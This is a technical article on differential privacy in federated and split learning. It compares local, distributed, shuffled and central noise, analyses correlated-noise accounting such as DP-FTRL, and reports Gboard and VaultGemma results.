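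Shuffling doesn't require secure aggregation. Each client adds moderate local noise and sends its report through a shuffler, which removes the sender's identity and mixes the reports. The server still sees every report but can't link it to a sender, so each client's report is hidden among the others. In an example from Talwar and colleagues with 10,000 clients, shuffling strengthens a local guarantee of ε = 4 to ε = 0.61 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. If the shuffler secretly works with the server, the clients still have their local guarantee of ε = 4, whereas clients using distributed noise have almost no protection if secure aggregation fails.

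*Amplification by Shuffling* (2018) connects this effect to the root-n gap. For the protocols the paper covers, shuffling strengthens a local guarantee by a factor of roughly √n. A local method therefore cannot have too small an error, because shuffling would turn it into a central method more accurate than any central method can be.

The accuracy gap between shuffling and central noise depends on the task and on how many messages each client may send. For counts, Capano and colleagues give an error that grows as √n with local noise and as log n with shuffling, but stays constant with central noise. *Private Aggregation from Fewer Anonymous Messages* shows that shuffling can also achieve constant error for sums if each client sends a fixed number of messages.

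Model updates are harder because they are long vectors. *Private Vector Mean Estimation in the Shuffle Model* (2024) reports that shuffling reaches the best possible error for vectors only when each client sends many messages. Talwar and colleagues note that when each client sends only one message, secure aggregation is much more accurate for averages, and its advantage grows with the size of the problem. Shuffling is therefore better suited to collecting statistics than to training large models.

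### Measured differences

In a recent comparison at equal ε, Capano and colleagues trained a network with about 90,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using 100 of 1,000 clients per round and δ = 10⁻⁵. Federated training without differential privacy reached 92.3% accuracy.

| Arrangement | Accuracy at ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central noise | 87.1% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| Distributed, allowing for 50 colluders | 80.0% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
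| Distributed, allowing for 99 colluders | 15.2% | 47.5% | 72.7% |
| Local noise | 39.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% |

Accuracy was 47.5 points lower with local noise than with central noise at ε = 1, and about 20 points lower at ε = 8. On pictures of clothing, the gap at ε = 1 was larger, with 78.0% accuracy for central noise and 16.7% for local noise, when guessing would get 10%. By the formula above, allowing for 99 colluders should give about the same noise as the local arrangement. In these runs the total noise was higher than that, and accuracy at ε = 1 was close to guessing. Because the task is easy and the network tiny, the figures are better evidence for how the arrangements rank than for how much accuracy a larger model would lose.

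Kairouz and colleagues tested larger models with no allowance for colluders. Given enough bits, distributed noise performed about as well as central noise, including on next-word prediction with 1,000 clients per round. However, their values of ε assume the attacker doesn't know which clients took part in each round. An analyst who only receives the model may not know this, but the server usually does because it contacts the clients itself, so the same noise gives a weaker guarantee against the server.

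Talwar and colleagues calculate an example with 2,500 rounds, in which each client takes part in 2% of them. The total ε is 0.8 if participation stays secret and above 100 if it doesn't. In their design, each client therefore decides at random whether to join. It splits its update into two random-looking parts, one for each of two servers, and sends them through relays that hide the sender. Each server adds up the parts it receives, and the servers combine only their totals, so the individual updates stay hidden as long as one of the two servers is honest. Each client sends a single message, which avoids most of the problems caused by clients dropping out.

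A trusted server can also coordinate the noise of successive rounds so that part of it cancels, which is difficult when different clients make the noise each time. *DMM* (Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou, 2024) has each round's clients pass their noise and gradients to the next round's clients in encrypted pieces. On next-word prediction, this was 5–6 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier distributed method at the same ε, and about as accurate as central noise. With 64 clients per round, the lower-communication version took 25.1 megabytes per client, compared with 16.2 for ordinary secure aggregation. The version with the best-optimised noise took 4.68 gigabytes, which is too much for a phone. The method also requires that dropouts and corrupted clients together make up less than half of each round's clients.

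### Google's new words

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, has to find words that many people have started to type without revealing words that only a few people use. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google replaced local noise with central noise here. In the old system, each phone added noise before uploading, which gave a guarantee of ε = 10 per device per day against a server that looked at individual reports. That system took weeks to run and often found no new words in languages with few users.

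In the new system, phones encrypt their words and upload them to a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that lets the phone verify which program it runs. That program limits how many words each phone can contribute, counts them, adds noise to the counts and releases only words whose noisy count is above a threshold. The guarantee is ε = ln 3, about 1.1, per device per week, so the output can at most triple an attacker's odds. In two days the system found 3,600 Indonesian words that Gboard lacked.

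Google got both a smaller ε and more words from the same change, which fits the root-n gap. But the new system also reached more devices, so the comparison was not controlled. The task was counting words, and a count is far easier to protect than an update with millions of parameters. The new guarantee also depends on the hardware, and Van Overveldt and Ramage acknowledge that such processors can leak information through side channels, such as the timing of operations.

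### A few hospitals or banks

Engineers call training across phones cross-device and training across a few organisations cross-silo. Bourgerie and colleagues report that most cross-silo projects are in healthcare and finance. With ten hospitals, the root-n gap is only a factor of 3.2, mainly because central noise is averaged over so few contributions. If the guarantee has to hide a whole hospital, a model with a million parameters and σ = 1 gets noise of length 100 C even with a trusted server.

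Such projects can instead protect single patient records. Each hospital runs DP-SGD on its own patients and adds the noise before sending anything, so the coordinating server sees only noisy gradients. The hospital acts as the trusted server for data it already holds. Suppose each of ten hospitals uses 1,000 records per step. Each hospital's average then has noise of length C, and the average over all ten has noise of length 0.32 C. With a trusted server holding all 10,000 records, the noise would be 0.1 C. The noise is therefore larger by a factor of the square root of the number of hospitals, rather than the number of records. Competing banks may accept the extra noise, since the guarantee doesn't depend on the other banks' honesty.

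This record-level guarantee does not hide facts about the organisation, such as how many of a hospital's patients have a certain disease. It also limits accuracy. Li (2026), in *General Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Federated Learning with Arbitrary Public-Transcript Interactions*, proves a lower bound on the error when each client protects its records within a total zCDP budget. The bound holds for any number of rounds, even if clients reuse the same records.

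Noise is harder to manage when clients hold different amounts of data. At the same σ, a clinic with 100 records per step has 100 times as much noise in its average as a hospital with 10,000. The clinic's noise dominates if the server gives both the same weight. Weighting them by size makes each add the same amount of noise to the result, although the clinic adds only about 1% of the data. Leaving the clinic out would give a less noisy average, but the model would learn nothing from its patients. Clients' data may also differ in kind, and Capano and colleagues expect federated training to lose more accuracy when, for example, each client holds only one class.

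A small group of organisations can also train a model without federated averaging. Each splits its records into encrypted parts for two or more servers, which train one model on the combined data without being able to read it. In Capano and colleagues' digit experiment, this reached 95.6% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 87.1% for federated training with central noise. Allowing for one of the two servers to collude lowered accuracy by at most a point. But one training step on 500 images took about 20 minutes, more than half of it spent on clipping, which is slow under encryption. None of the systems of this kind in their survey protected all of one person's records together.

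## Noise on activations and embeddings

In split learning, the server needs a separate activation (the output of the client's layers) for every example, because it makes a prediction for each. The same is true when an operator divides a large model between several machines, each of which receives the activations from the machine before it. In vertical federated learning, parties such as a bank and a hospital hold different columns of data about the same people. Each party's network turns its columns into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like an activation, and a server combines the embeddings into a prediction.

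### One noisy training step

Du, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *DP-Forward*, worked out a formal method for BERT, a small language model. A training step goes like this:

1. The client runs its layers on one example.
2. It rescales the resulting activation to a fixed length C, or shortens it only if it is longer than C.
3. It adds independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate and sends the result, with the label, to the server.
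4. The server trains its own layers on the noisy activation as in ordinary split learning, and returns a gradient if the client's layers are also to learn.

The server computes that gradient from values it already has, so the gradient tells it nothing new about the input. But the client's own update uses the raw input again. If clients then share their updated layers, as they do when combining split and federated learning, they release private information a second time. *SplitFed* (2020) therefore applies DP-SGD to the client's layers, and notes that preventing leakage from the activations requires separate noise.

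A client can also add the noise earlier, at the input or between two of its own layers, as *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning* (2023) points out. Any further computation on the noised values is post-processing, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

### Noise 33 times as long as the signal

Suppose the activation has 768 coordinates, as in BERT, and C is 1. Two activations of length 1 lie 2 apart if they point in opposite directions. The noise has to hide this whole distance, because the server must not be able to distinguish any input from any other. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s and a distance Δ, Du and colleagues use the exact condition

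Φ(Δ/2s − εs/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2s − εs/Δ) ≤ δ

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the smallest s that works is 0.60 times Δ, or 1.20. The noise vector then has a length of about 1.20 × √768 ≈ 33, while the signal has a length of 1.

This noise is for a single release of one example's activation. If a trusted party could average 1,000 activations and add the noise once, the noise in the average would have a length of only 0.03. But the server can't use an average because each example has its own label. Noise on activations is therefore local noise and carries the accuracy penalty of local noise.

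As with gradients, the ratio overstates the damage, because the server may need only a few of the 768 directions. Along any single direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.20. For two equally common classes, accuracy can be highest when their activations point in exactly opposite directions. The best possible classifier then labels Φ(1/1.20), or 80%, of the noisy activations correctly.

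The noise also protects better than ε = 8 implies. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (Gu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism by the distance between two bell curves that are as hard to tell apart as the noisy activations of two texts. That distance is 2C/s standard deviations, or 1.67 here. An attacker deciding which of two texts produced an activation, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would detect the right one about 25% of the time. The definition with ε = 8 alone would allow almost 100%.

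That guarantee covers one vector. Gu and colleagues protect users' queries to a finished model by adding noise to each token's vector separately. If every token in a 100-token message could be different, the distance between the bell curves would grow by a factor of √100, or 10, to about 17 standard deviations, which is practically no protection for the message as a whole. Du and colleagues avoid this by treating all the activations for a text as one vector and limiting its length. With 128 tokens, that vector has 98,304 coordinates, and the noise is about 376 times as long as the signal.

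### Layers and passes

The server's remaining layers also have to process the noise. A single layer can learn to ignore directions that carry no signal. When Du and colleagues compressed the final activation from 768 coordinates to 16, which cuts the length of the noise to less than 5, accuracy on one task at ε = 8 rose only from 87.4% to 88.3%. But if many layers follow, they mix the noise with the signal before the model makes its prediction. Adding the noise near the end of the model avoids this, but the client then has to run most of the model, and many clients choose split learning because they cannot.

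Each pass over the data also releases a new noisy activation for every example, and the privacy losses add up. The client can avoid this by freezing its layers. Each example's activation then stays the same, so the server can keep one noisy copy and reuse it in every pass without further privacy loss, but the client's layers are not trained on the private data.

Noise on activations lowers accuracy more than noise that a trusted server adds to a summed gradient, but it can lower accuracy much less than local noise on gradients. BERT has about 110 million parameters, so if a client added the same noise to the gradient from a single example, the noise would be more than 12,000 times as long as the signal.

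### Labels and the returning gradient

Private labels need their own protection, usually randomised response. With k possible labels, the client sends the true one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise sends one of the others at random. *Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning* (2023) describes the two-label case, where the client flips the label with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), which is 27% at ε = 1 and 5% at ε = 3.

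Some systems add noise only to the labels. The resulting guarantee, called label DP, does not cover the inputs. Du and colleagues add that it may not keep the labels secret either, because a server that sees the raw inputs can train a good model and use it to predict the labels.

A language model learns to predict the next token, so its labels are the input text shifted by one position. Randomised response doesn't work here because there are too many possible labels. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ε = 8, the client would send the true token only 5.6% of the time.

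The client can instead keep the labels. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes a three-part split in which the client holds the first and last layers and the server holds the middle. The client computes the error and sends the server a gradient, which doubles the communication. This gradient depends on the private labels, so it is a new release and needs its own clipping and noise.

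Omitting that noise can undo another defence. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, studied a system built on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Each message from the client contained 32 real activations and 48 decoys, all clipped and with noise added. The client then sent back a gradient without noise. The decoys did not contribute to the error, so their gradients were exactly zero, and the server could identify the real activations in all 4,096 messages in each run.

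The system had passed an earlier privacy test that covered only the activations. Clipping the gradient and adding noise to it hid the real rows again and raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats. Politis and Pappas state no ε for either kind of noise. By the condition above, the noise on the activations corresponds to an ε of about 40 for one row in one release.

### When each party holds different columns

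In vertical federated learning, each party releases an embedding of the same person. If four parties each clip their embedding to length C and add their own noise, changing all of one person's data can move the combined vector of four embeddings by 4C, compared with 2C for a single party's embedding. Each party therefore has to double its noise to protect the whole person as strongly as one party's columns are already protected.

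An operator therefore has to say whether the guarantee covers one party's columns or the whole person. *PBM-VFL* (2025) analyses both, calling them feature privacy and sample privacy. Its parties randomly convert their embeddings to integers, which provides the privacy and shortens the messages. *Data Privatization in Vertical Federated Learning with Client-wise Missing Problem* (2025) gives each party its own ε, so a hospital can choose a stricter one than a retailer. With a single party, its definition reduces to ordinary differential privacy. In *BVFLMSP* (2026), a survival prediction method with an (ε, δ) bound, the parties add noise to their input features before training. They also clip their embeddings.

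### DP-Forward's results

*DP-Forward* has the most detailed experiments with a formal guarantee. Du and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using one dataset of single sentences and one of longer reviews. They added noise to the final 768-coordinate activation during both training and testing, but not to the labels. The table compares their accuracies with the highest accuracy possible under the required noise when the two classes are equally common, calculated as in the 80% example.

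| ε | Required noise per coordinate | Highest possible accuracy | Reported, sentences | Reported, longer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 55% | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 60% | 66.9% | 62.2% |
| 4 | 2.2 | 68% | 77.4% | 70.9% |
| 8 | 1.2 | 80% | 87.4% | 81.1% |

All eight reported accuracies are above the limit, probably because the experiments used too little noise. Half the required noise would allow all eight results, and a program would add exactly that much if it took the maximum distance between two activations to be C instead of 2C. Du and colleagues also give a noise variance of about 0.6 at ε = 8, although their own condition requires 1.44. With half the noise, the guarantee at the bottom of the table would be about ε = 19 instead of 8.

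This also casts doubt on their comparison with DP-SGD, in which they randomised the labels and assumed that a shuffler hides who sent each activation. That assumption allows a much smaller ε for the same noise. At a shuffled ε of about 1, accuracy on the sentences was 88.7% with noise on the final activation, 86.5% with DP-SGD and 91.8% without privacy. The position of the noise mattered far more than the choice of method, since accuracy was only 60.6% with noise right after the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Shuffling also hides only who wrote a sentence, so its content is protected by the noise alone, with a weaker guarantee than ε = 1.

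A user can add the same noise when querying the finished model to protect the query, whereas DP-SGD protects only the training data. This advantage doesn't depend on the exact ε. In attacks that reconstruct text from the activations of such queries, *DP-Forward* cut the success rate by up to 88 percentage points, while DP-SGD didn't help.

### Noise without a budget

Many split-learning defences add noise without limiting the length of the activations. They have no ε, because without a limit no amount of noise can hide every possible difference between two inputs. A network trained with such noise could also learn to produce larger activations, which would make the noise relatively smaller. Without an ε, the only evidence of privacy is how well particular attacks do.

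In *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks*, Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2021) added noise to the activations of a network trained on handwritten digits. They drew the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Their attacker trained a second network to reconstruct the images from these activations. At a noise scale of 0.1, the reconstructions were almost complete. At 0.5 they kept the broad shape of the digit, and at 1.0 nothing recognisable remained. Networks trained with noise of up to 0.5 still reached about 98% accuracy.

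These results are weak evidence about harder data or a better attacker. Titcombe and colleagues also cite earlier work on heart recordings that did state a privacy budget. In that work, noise on the activations lowered accuracy from 98.9% to roughly 90% at ε = 10.

With current language models, uncalibrated noise has done much worse. In *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each split into three parts, with the client holding the first five layers and the last one. In one test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to sort customers' banking requests into 77 categories. Gaussian noise on the activations lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 52.5%, below the 54.3% the model achieved before fine-tuning. The strongest attack still recovered the requests with a word-overlap score of 0.97 out of 1, the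 same as without the noise.

According to Jin and colleagues, the noise fails because the server can use the same predictions that training is meant to improve. The server has a copy of the client's layers, so it can run the rest of the model on the activations and get the predicted tokens, which are the private text. Noise strong enough to spoil these predictions for the server also spoils them for training, and the server recovers the text more accurately as training improves them.

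They also tested a defence that does have an ε, which they set to 0.2 in the banking test. Accuracy was 62.4%, and the strongest attack still scored 0.96. This ε comes from a looser definition, in which the allowed factor grows with the distance between two embeddings, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary ε of 0.2.

Their own method replaces the noise with two small networks that the client keeps secret. One distorts the activations before the client sends them, and the other repairs what the server sends back. In the banking test, accuracy was 66.4% and the strongest attack's score fell to 0.08. This method has no formal guarantee either. The attacker had no access to the secret networks, so it trained its reconstruction network on undistorted activations. An attacker who obtained some distorted examples with known text might do much better.

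All these attacks assume a server that follows the training protocol. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* cites work in which actively dishonest servers defeated some split-learning schemes that use differential privacy noise.

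## Spending the budget over many rounds

To state a budget for a whole training run, the operator has to add up the privacy lost in every round. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) makes this addition simple.

### Adding up the losses

Suppose a device contributes an update of length C to one round, and the server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC. The privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the probability ratio in the guessing game, then follows a bell curve with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². zCDP describes the round by one number, ρ, which here equals the mean loss.

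The formal definition also covers other kinds of noise. Let P and Q be the probabilities of an output with and without the device's data. An algorithm satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every α above 1,

1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P/Q)^α] ≤ ρα

where E is the average over outputs drawn according to Q, and the same holds with P and Q swapped. Roughly, large losses must be no more likely than under a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ.

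With independent noise in each round, the means and variances of the losses add up, so the values of ρ do too. Rounds that a device skips cost it nothing. A device that takes part k times therefore has a total cost of

ρ = k / (2σ²)

and the total converts to the usual pair of numbers by

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

Here ρ is the average loss and the rest is a safety margin. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the margin is about 6.8 standard deviations of the loss. With σ = 7, one participation gives ε = 0.98 and four give 1.98, whereas adding the epsilons would give 3.92. Quadrupling the number of participations roughly doubles ε as long as ρ is small.

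The conversion slightly overstates ε. For ρ = 0.89 it gives ε = 9.9, but *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 9.01 for several keyboard models with that ρ. The exact condition for Gaussian noise gives practically the same value as the paper.

### What random sampling saves

The cost above assumes an attacker who knows which rounds a record took part in. Suppose instead that each record secretly joins a round with probability p, independently of the others, and the round would be (ε, δ)-private for a record that was certain to take part. According to Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, sampling lowers δ to pδ and ε to

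ln(1 + p · (e^ε − 1))

For p = 0.001, an ε of 1 falls to 0.0017, but an ε of 10 falls only to 3.1. Sampling therefore helps most when each round already has a lot of noise.

Using this formula for every round and combining the results loses much of the benefit. Abadi and colleagues gave an example with σ = 4, p = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, in which each record takes part about 100 times. If the attacker knew which steps those were, ρ would be 100/32, or about 3.1, which means ε = 15 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For the same noise, a standard composition theorem that accounts for sampling gave ε = 9.34, and their own method gave 1.26.

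The difference arises because the loss in a sampled step does not follow a bell curve. Usually the record is absent and the output reveals almost nothing about it, but occasionally the loss is much larger. A single ε for each step describes only the bad cases, and a single ρ does not fit this pattern well. Abadi and colleagues instead tracked many averages of the loss. Later programs, called numerical accountants, compute the whole distribution of the loss for one step and combine it over all the steps. Pillutla and colleagues note that existing software can do this for DP-SGD using only the number of steps, the sampling probability and σ.

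### Why phones break the assumption

These savings require random sampling, but with phones the server can't choose from the whole population. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, explain that a phone joins only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered WiFi, so the number available varies a lot over time. If a round needs 1,000 phones and only 1,000 are available, the server has to take them all, so the selection isn't random.

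Participation can be uneven across phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese keyboard model that Google trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. Phones that were available often, or when few others were, were more likely to take part.

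Without the extra privacy that sampling provides, DP-SGD needs so much noise at moderate privacy budgets that accuracy falls sharply. Google therefore adopted DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), whose privacy guarantee holds no matter which phones are available. DP-FTRL uses less of the privacy budget by correlating the noise across rounds.

### Three rounds of noise that partly cancels

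In the simplest form of training, the current model is the starting model plus a multiple of the sum of all updates so far. An error in one update therefore does little harm if a later error cancels it. DP-FTRL adds noise in one round and subtracts part of that noise later.

Take three rounds, with each device contributing to only one of them. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be independent Gaussian draws of equal variance. The server adds

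- z₁ in round 1
- z₂ − ½z₁ in round 2
- z₃ − ½z₂ in round 3

After three rounds, the noise in the running total is ½z₁ + ½z₂ + z₃. Its variance is ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5 times that of one draw, compared with 3 times for independent noise.

But each draw now needs a larger variance, because an attacker who sees all three noisy updates can undo the cancellation. Adding half of the first update to the second removes z₁, leaving z₂ as the only noise, but it also adds half of whatever a device contributed in round 1. Adding half of that result to the third update leaves only z₃ as noise, along with a quarter of the round 1 contribution. A round 1 contribution of length C therefore appears three times, with lengths C, C/2 and C/4, each against independent noise. The squares of 1, ½ and ¼ add up to 1.3125, so each draw needs 1.3125 times the variance to keep the same ρ. The final variance is 1.5 × 1.3125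 ≈ 1.97, still well below 3.

The table gives the variances at equal privacy, in multiples of σ²C².

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, in each update | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlated noise, in each update | 1.31 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Independent noise, in the running total | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Correlated noise, in the running total | 1.31 | 1.64 | 1.97 |

Cancelling part of the previous round's noise makes each update noisier than independent noise would, but the model is more accurate from round 2 onwards, and the advantage grows with the length of training. With independent noise, the variance of the running total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n. Pillutla and colleagues show that it grows only as √n if each round cancels a fraction 1 − 1/√n of the previous draw. After 2,000 rounds, that is a factor of about 45 instead of 2,000. More elaborate patterns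 reduce the growth to a power of log n.

The first version of DP-FTRL combined its noise draws in a fixed tree pattern. Matrix-factorisation DP-FTRL instead represents the pattern as a matrix and uses a computer search to find one with a small error at a given ρ. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) traces the idea to a method for answering many counting queries about one database. With an unstructured matrix, the server would have to store or regenerate the noise from all earlier rounds. Gboard's current system uses a buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) matrix, so the server keeps only a few running combinations of past noise, each the size of the model.

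Pillutla and colleagues acknowledge that the search minimises a proxy, the error in the running totals. No rigorous theory predicts how good the final model will be for a given pattern.

### How often a device takes part, and how far apart

Most devices contribute more than once, and with correlated noise the timing of those contributions matters. Suppose a device in the three-round example contributes in rounds 1 and 2, both times in the same direction. In the attacker's calculation above, the combined contributions have lengths of 1, 1½ and ¾ times C, and the squares of these lengths add up to 3.81C². If the device contributes in rounds 1 and 3 instead, the lengths are 1, ½ and 1¼ times C, and the squares add up to 2.81C². With independent noise, the total would be 2C² in both cases.

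Two quantities therefore determine the cost at a given noise level and pattern:

- **Maximum participations:** the largest number of rounds that any device takes part in.
- **Minimum separation:** the smallest number of rounds between two participations of the same device.

The operator finds the worst schedule that these limits allow and adds up the squares for it. If S² is the result in multiples of C², and ν is the standard deviation of one draw divided by C, then

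ρ = S² / (2ν²)

This formula is simple because a whole run with a fixed schedule amounts to one release with Gaussian noise, as *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) points out. Independent noise is the special case in which S² = k.

Both limits are practical for phones. Each phone records when it last took part and waits a set time before joining again. Because rounds vary in length, the operator has to calculate the actual separation from when each round finished.

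### Gboard from 2022 to 2024

Google first used DP-FTRL in production for a model that suggests the next word to people typing Spanish in Spain. McMahan and Thakurta report that training took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones in each round and each phone taking part at most once every 24 hours. The guarantee was ρ = 0.81 for all the data on a device. Xu and Zhang (2024) give this as ε = 8.9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*.

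In 2023, Xu and colleagues made phones wait 144 hours, instead of 24, before taking part in training again. The smallest gap between a phone's participations rose from 313 rounds to 526, no phone took part more than three times, and ρ fell to 0.35. Xu and Zhang report that replacing the tree pattern with matrix factorisation then cut the model's ε from 5.37 to 3.42 with the same number of phones per round.

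A longer wait helps only if there are enough phones. With 6,500 phones per round, a population of one million runs out after 153 rounds, so the minimum separation cannot exceed that. Xu and colleagues used a noise multiplier of 7 for all their models, but the guarantees varied widely. The model for Portugal, with about 830,000 phones, had ρ = 1.86 after only 530 rounds, while the one for Brazil, with about 16.6 million, had ρ = 0.45 after 3,600 rounds.

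Using more phones per round can also improve privacy. Xu and colleagues compared 500 phones and a multiplier of 0.54 with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7, which leaves the noise in the average about the same. On more than three language tasks, the final models with 6,500 phones were about as good or slightly better. The larger multiplier gives much stronger privacy, even though each phone may have to take part more often. In 2024, Brazil's model reached ε = 0.994 with more than 12,000 phones per round and at most two participations per phone in 2,000 rounds. Xu and Zhang believed this was the first announced ε below 1 for a model trained directly on user data.

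### A better schedule in 2026

In September 2026, Daly and colleagues described a new system in which each phone uploads its training data once, in encrypted form. After the uploads arrive, a program whose code outsiders can inspect trains the model in a trusted execution environment. The program does not have to wait for phones during training, so it can plan every participation in advance.

For an English model, the system collected 11.8 million uploads. At 6,500 uploads per round, using each one once takes about 1,800 rounds, so 5,000 rounds require fewer than three full passes. Each device took part at most 3 times, with participations at least 1,822 rounds apart. In the older system, a device could take part up to 8 times in 5,000 rounds, with gaps as short as 561 rounds.

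To reach ρ = 0.232 at 5,000 rounds, the older system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54, while the new one needed 5.16. By the formula for independent noise, cutting participations from 8 to 3 would reduce the multiplier by a factor of 1.63. The actual factor was 1.85, and the wider spacing probably explains much of the difference.

Under the planned schedule, the required noise also jumps at certain points. A third pass over these uploads begins after about 3,640 rounds, and from then on the noise has to cover three participations instead of two. Daly and colleagues advise stopping training just before such a jump.

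They then tested models from the new system on Gboard users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The table compares the best new model with the English model already in use. The ε values are for δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and come from the simple conversion. The last two rows treat each guarantee as a single Gaussian release, and the row on odds does not account for δ.

| | Model in use | New model |
|---|---|---|
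| ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| ε | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Training time | two months | three weeks |
| An attacker's odds rise by at most a factor of | about 4,100 | about 110 |
| Devices an attacker can detect with 1% false alarms | at most 12% | at most 5% |

Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected were about the same with both models. The new model therefore provided stronger privacy without making typing measurably worse for users, although we can't tell from the test how much of the gain came from the schedule. The new system also trains on more people's data. For the Japanese model, it collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all, while the older system reached only 8.5 million phones in 38 days.

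The apparent size of the gain depends on the measure. The threefold cut in ρ reduces ε by less than a factor of two, because most of ε comes from the safety margin, which grows with the square root of ρ. But the bound on the attacker's odds falls by a factor of almost 40. The ρ of 0.641 was also recalculated as if the older model had used the same noise mechanism as the new one.

### Noise multipliers that can't be compared

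The formula for independent noise would give the wrong budget for this system. With 3 participations and a multiplier of 5.16, k/(2σ²) is 0.056, but the reported ρ is 0.232, about four times as large. The multiplier is the size of one noise draw relative to the clipping norm, and it doesn't reflect that an attacker can find traces of each contribution in later rounds too.

Independent noise with a multiplier of only 2.54 would give the same ρ for 3 participations. But none of that noise would cancel, so after 5,000 rounds the noise in the running total would have a standard deviation of about 180 C, and the model can end up noisier even though the multiplier is smaller.

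Pillutla and colleagues also define the multiplier differently, dividing the size of a draw by S·C rather than by C, which would turn 5.16 into about 1.47 for the same run. The comparison between 9.54 and 5.16 is approximate, because the two systems used different noise patterns. Daly and colleagues say it understates the improvement, because the new pattern also harms the model less at a given multiplier.

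### Combining sampling with correlated noise

A data centre operator can sample at random, so both methods are available. Pillutla and colleagues reproduce results for a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs. At ε of about 3 and above, correlated noise without sampling gave higher accuracy than independent noise with sampling. Combining correlated noise with sampling was better than independent noise at every ε tested. Correlated noise adds little benefit when the privacy budget is very strict or when each batch contains most of the data.

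Combining sampling with correlated noise is difficult to analyse because the standard accounting methods for sampling assume independent noise in each round. One solution divides the data into b blocks, samples from one block per round in a fixed order, and uses a noise pattern in which the traces of a contribution disappear after b rounds, so traces from different participations never overlap. Pillutla and colleagues show that the accounting then reduces to that of ordinary DP-SGD with fewer steps and a higher sampling probability.

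*Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) computes privacy bounds directly for another way of forming random batches, where earlier methods relied on repeated simulation. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) extends the privacy benefit of sampling to noise patterns that pass a simple test, but leaves open whether commonly used patterns such as BLT pass it.

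Gboard doesn't yet benefit from sampling because the operator, who can't read the encrypted uploads, can still see which ones the program uses in each round. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding this by shuffling the uploads in a way that others can verify, or by having the program request more uploads than it needs and secretly use only some of them. The provable ρ would then fall without any additional noise.

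## Budgets at which trained models have stayed useful

Gboard's models stay useful at single-digit values of ε, even when the privacy guarantee covers all the data on a phone, but they are small and perform one narrow task. For larger language models, nearly all the measurements come from training within a single data centre, where one operator holds the whole dataset and adds the noise.

These results are roughly a best case for distributed training, because a single operator can sample records at random, use batches as large as its chips allow, and add the noise once, without adding extra in case participants drop out or collude. A federation with the same model, records and ε would need at least as much noise, and usually more. However, a federation may reach records that no single operator could collect, and more data reduces the accuracy lost at a given ε.

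### A language model trained privately from the start

Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, on 2,048 chips for 100,000 steps. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training data was about 13 trillion tokens of web documents, code and science articles, the same mixture Google had used for Gemma 2. At roughly 518,000 sequences per step, the run processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over the data.

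The *VaultGemma* report compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size that Google trained without differential privacy. The table adds the score that guessing would get. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, ARC consists of school science questions, PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions without answer choices.

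| Benchmark | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Share of the gain over guessing that VaultGemma keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 68.0% | 77.4% | 66% |
| ARC, easy questions | 25% | 51.8% | 71.3% | 58% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 39.1% | 61.0% | 39% |
| TriviaQA | about 0% | 11.2% | 39.8% | 28% |
| ARC, challenge questions | 25% | 26.5% | 38.3% | 11% |

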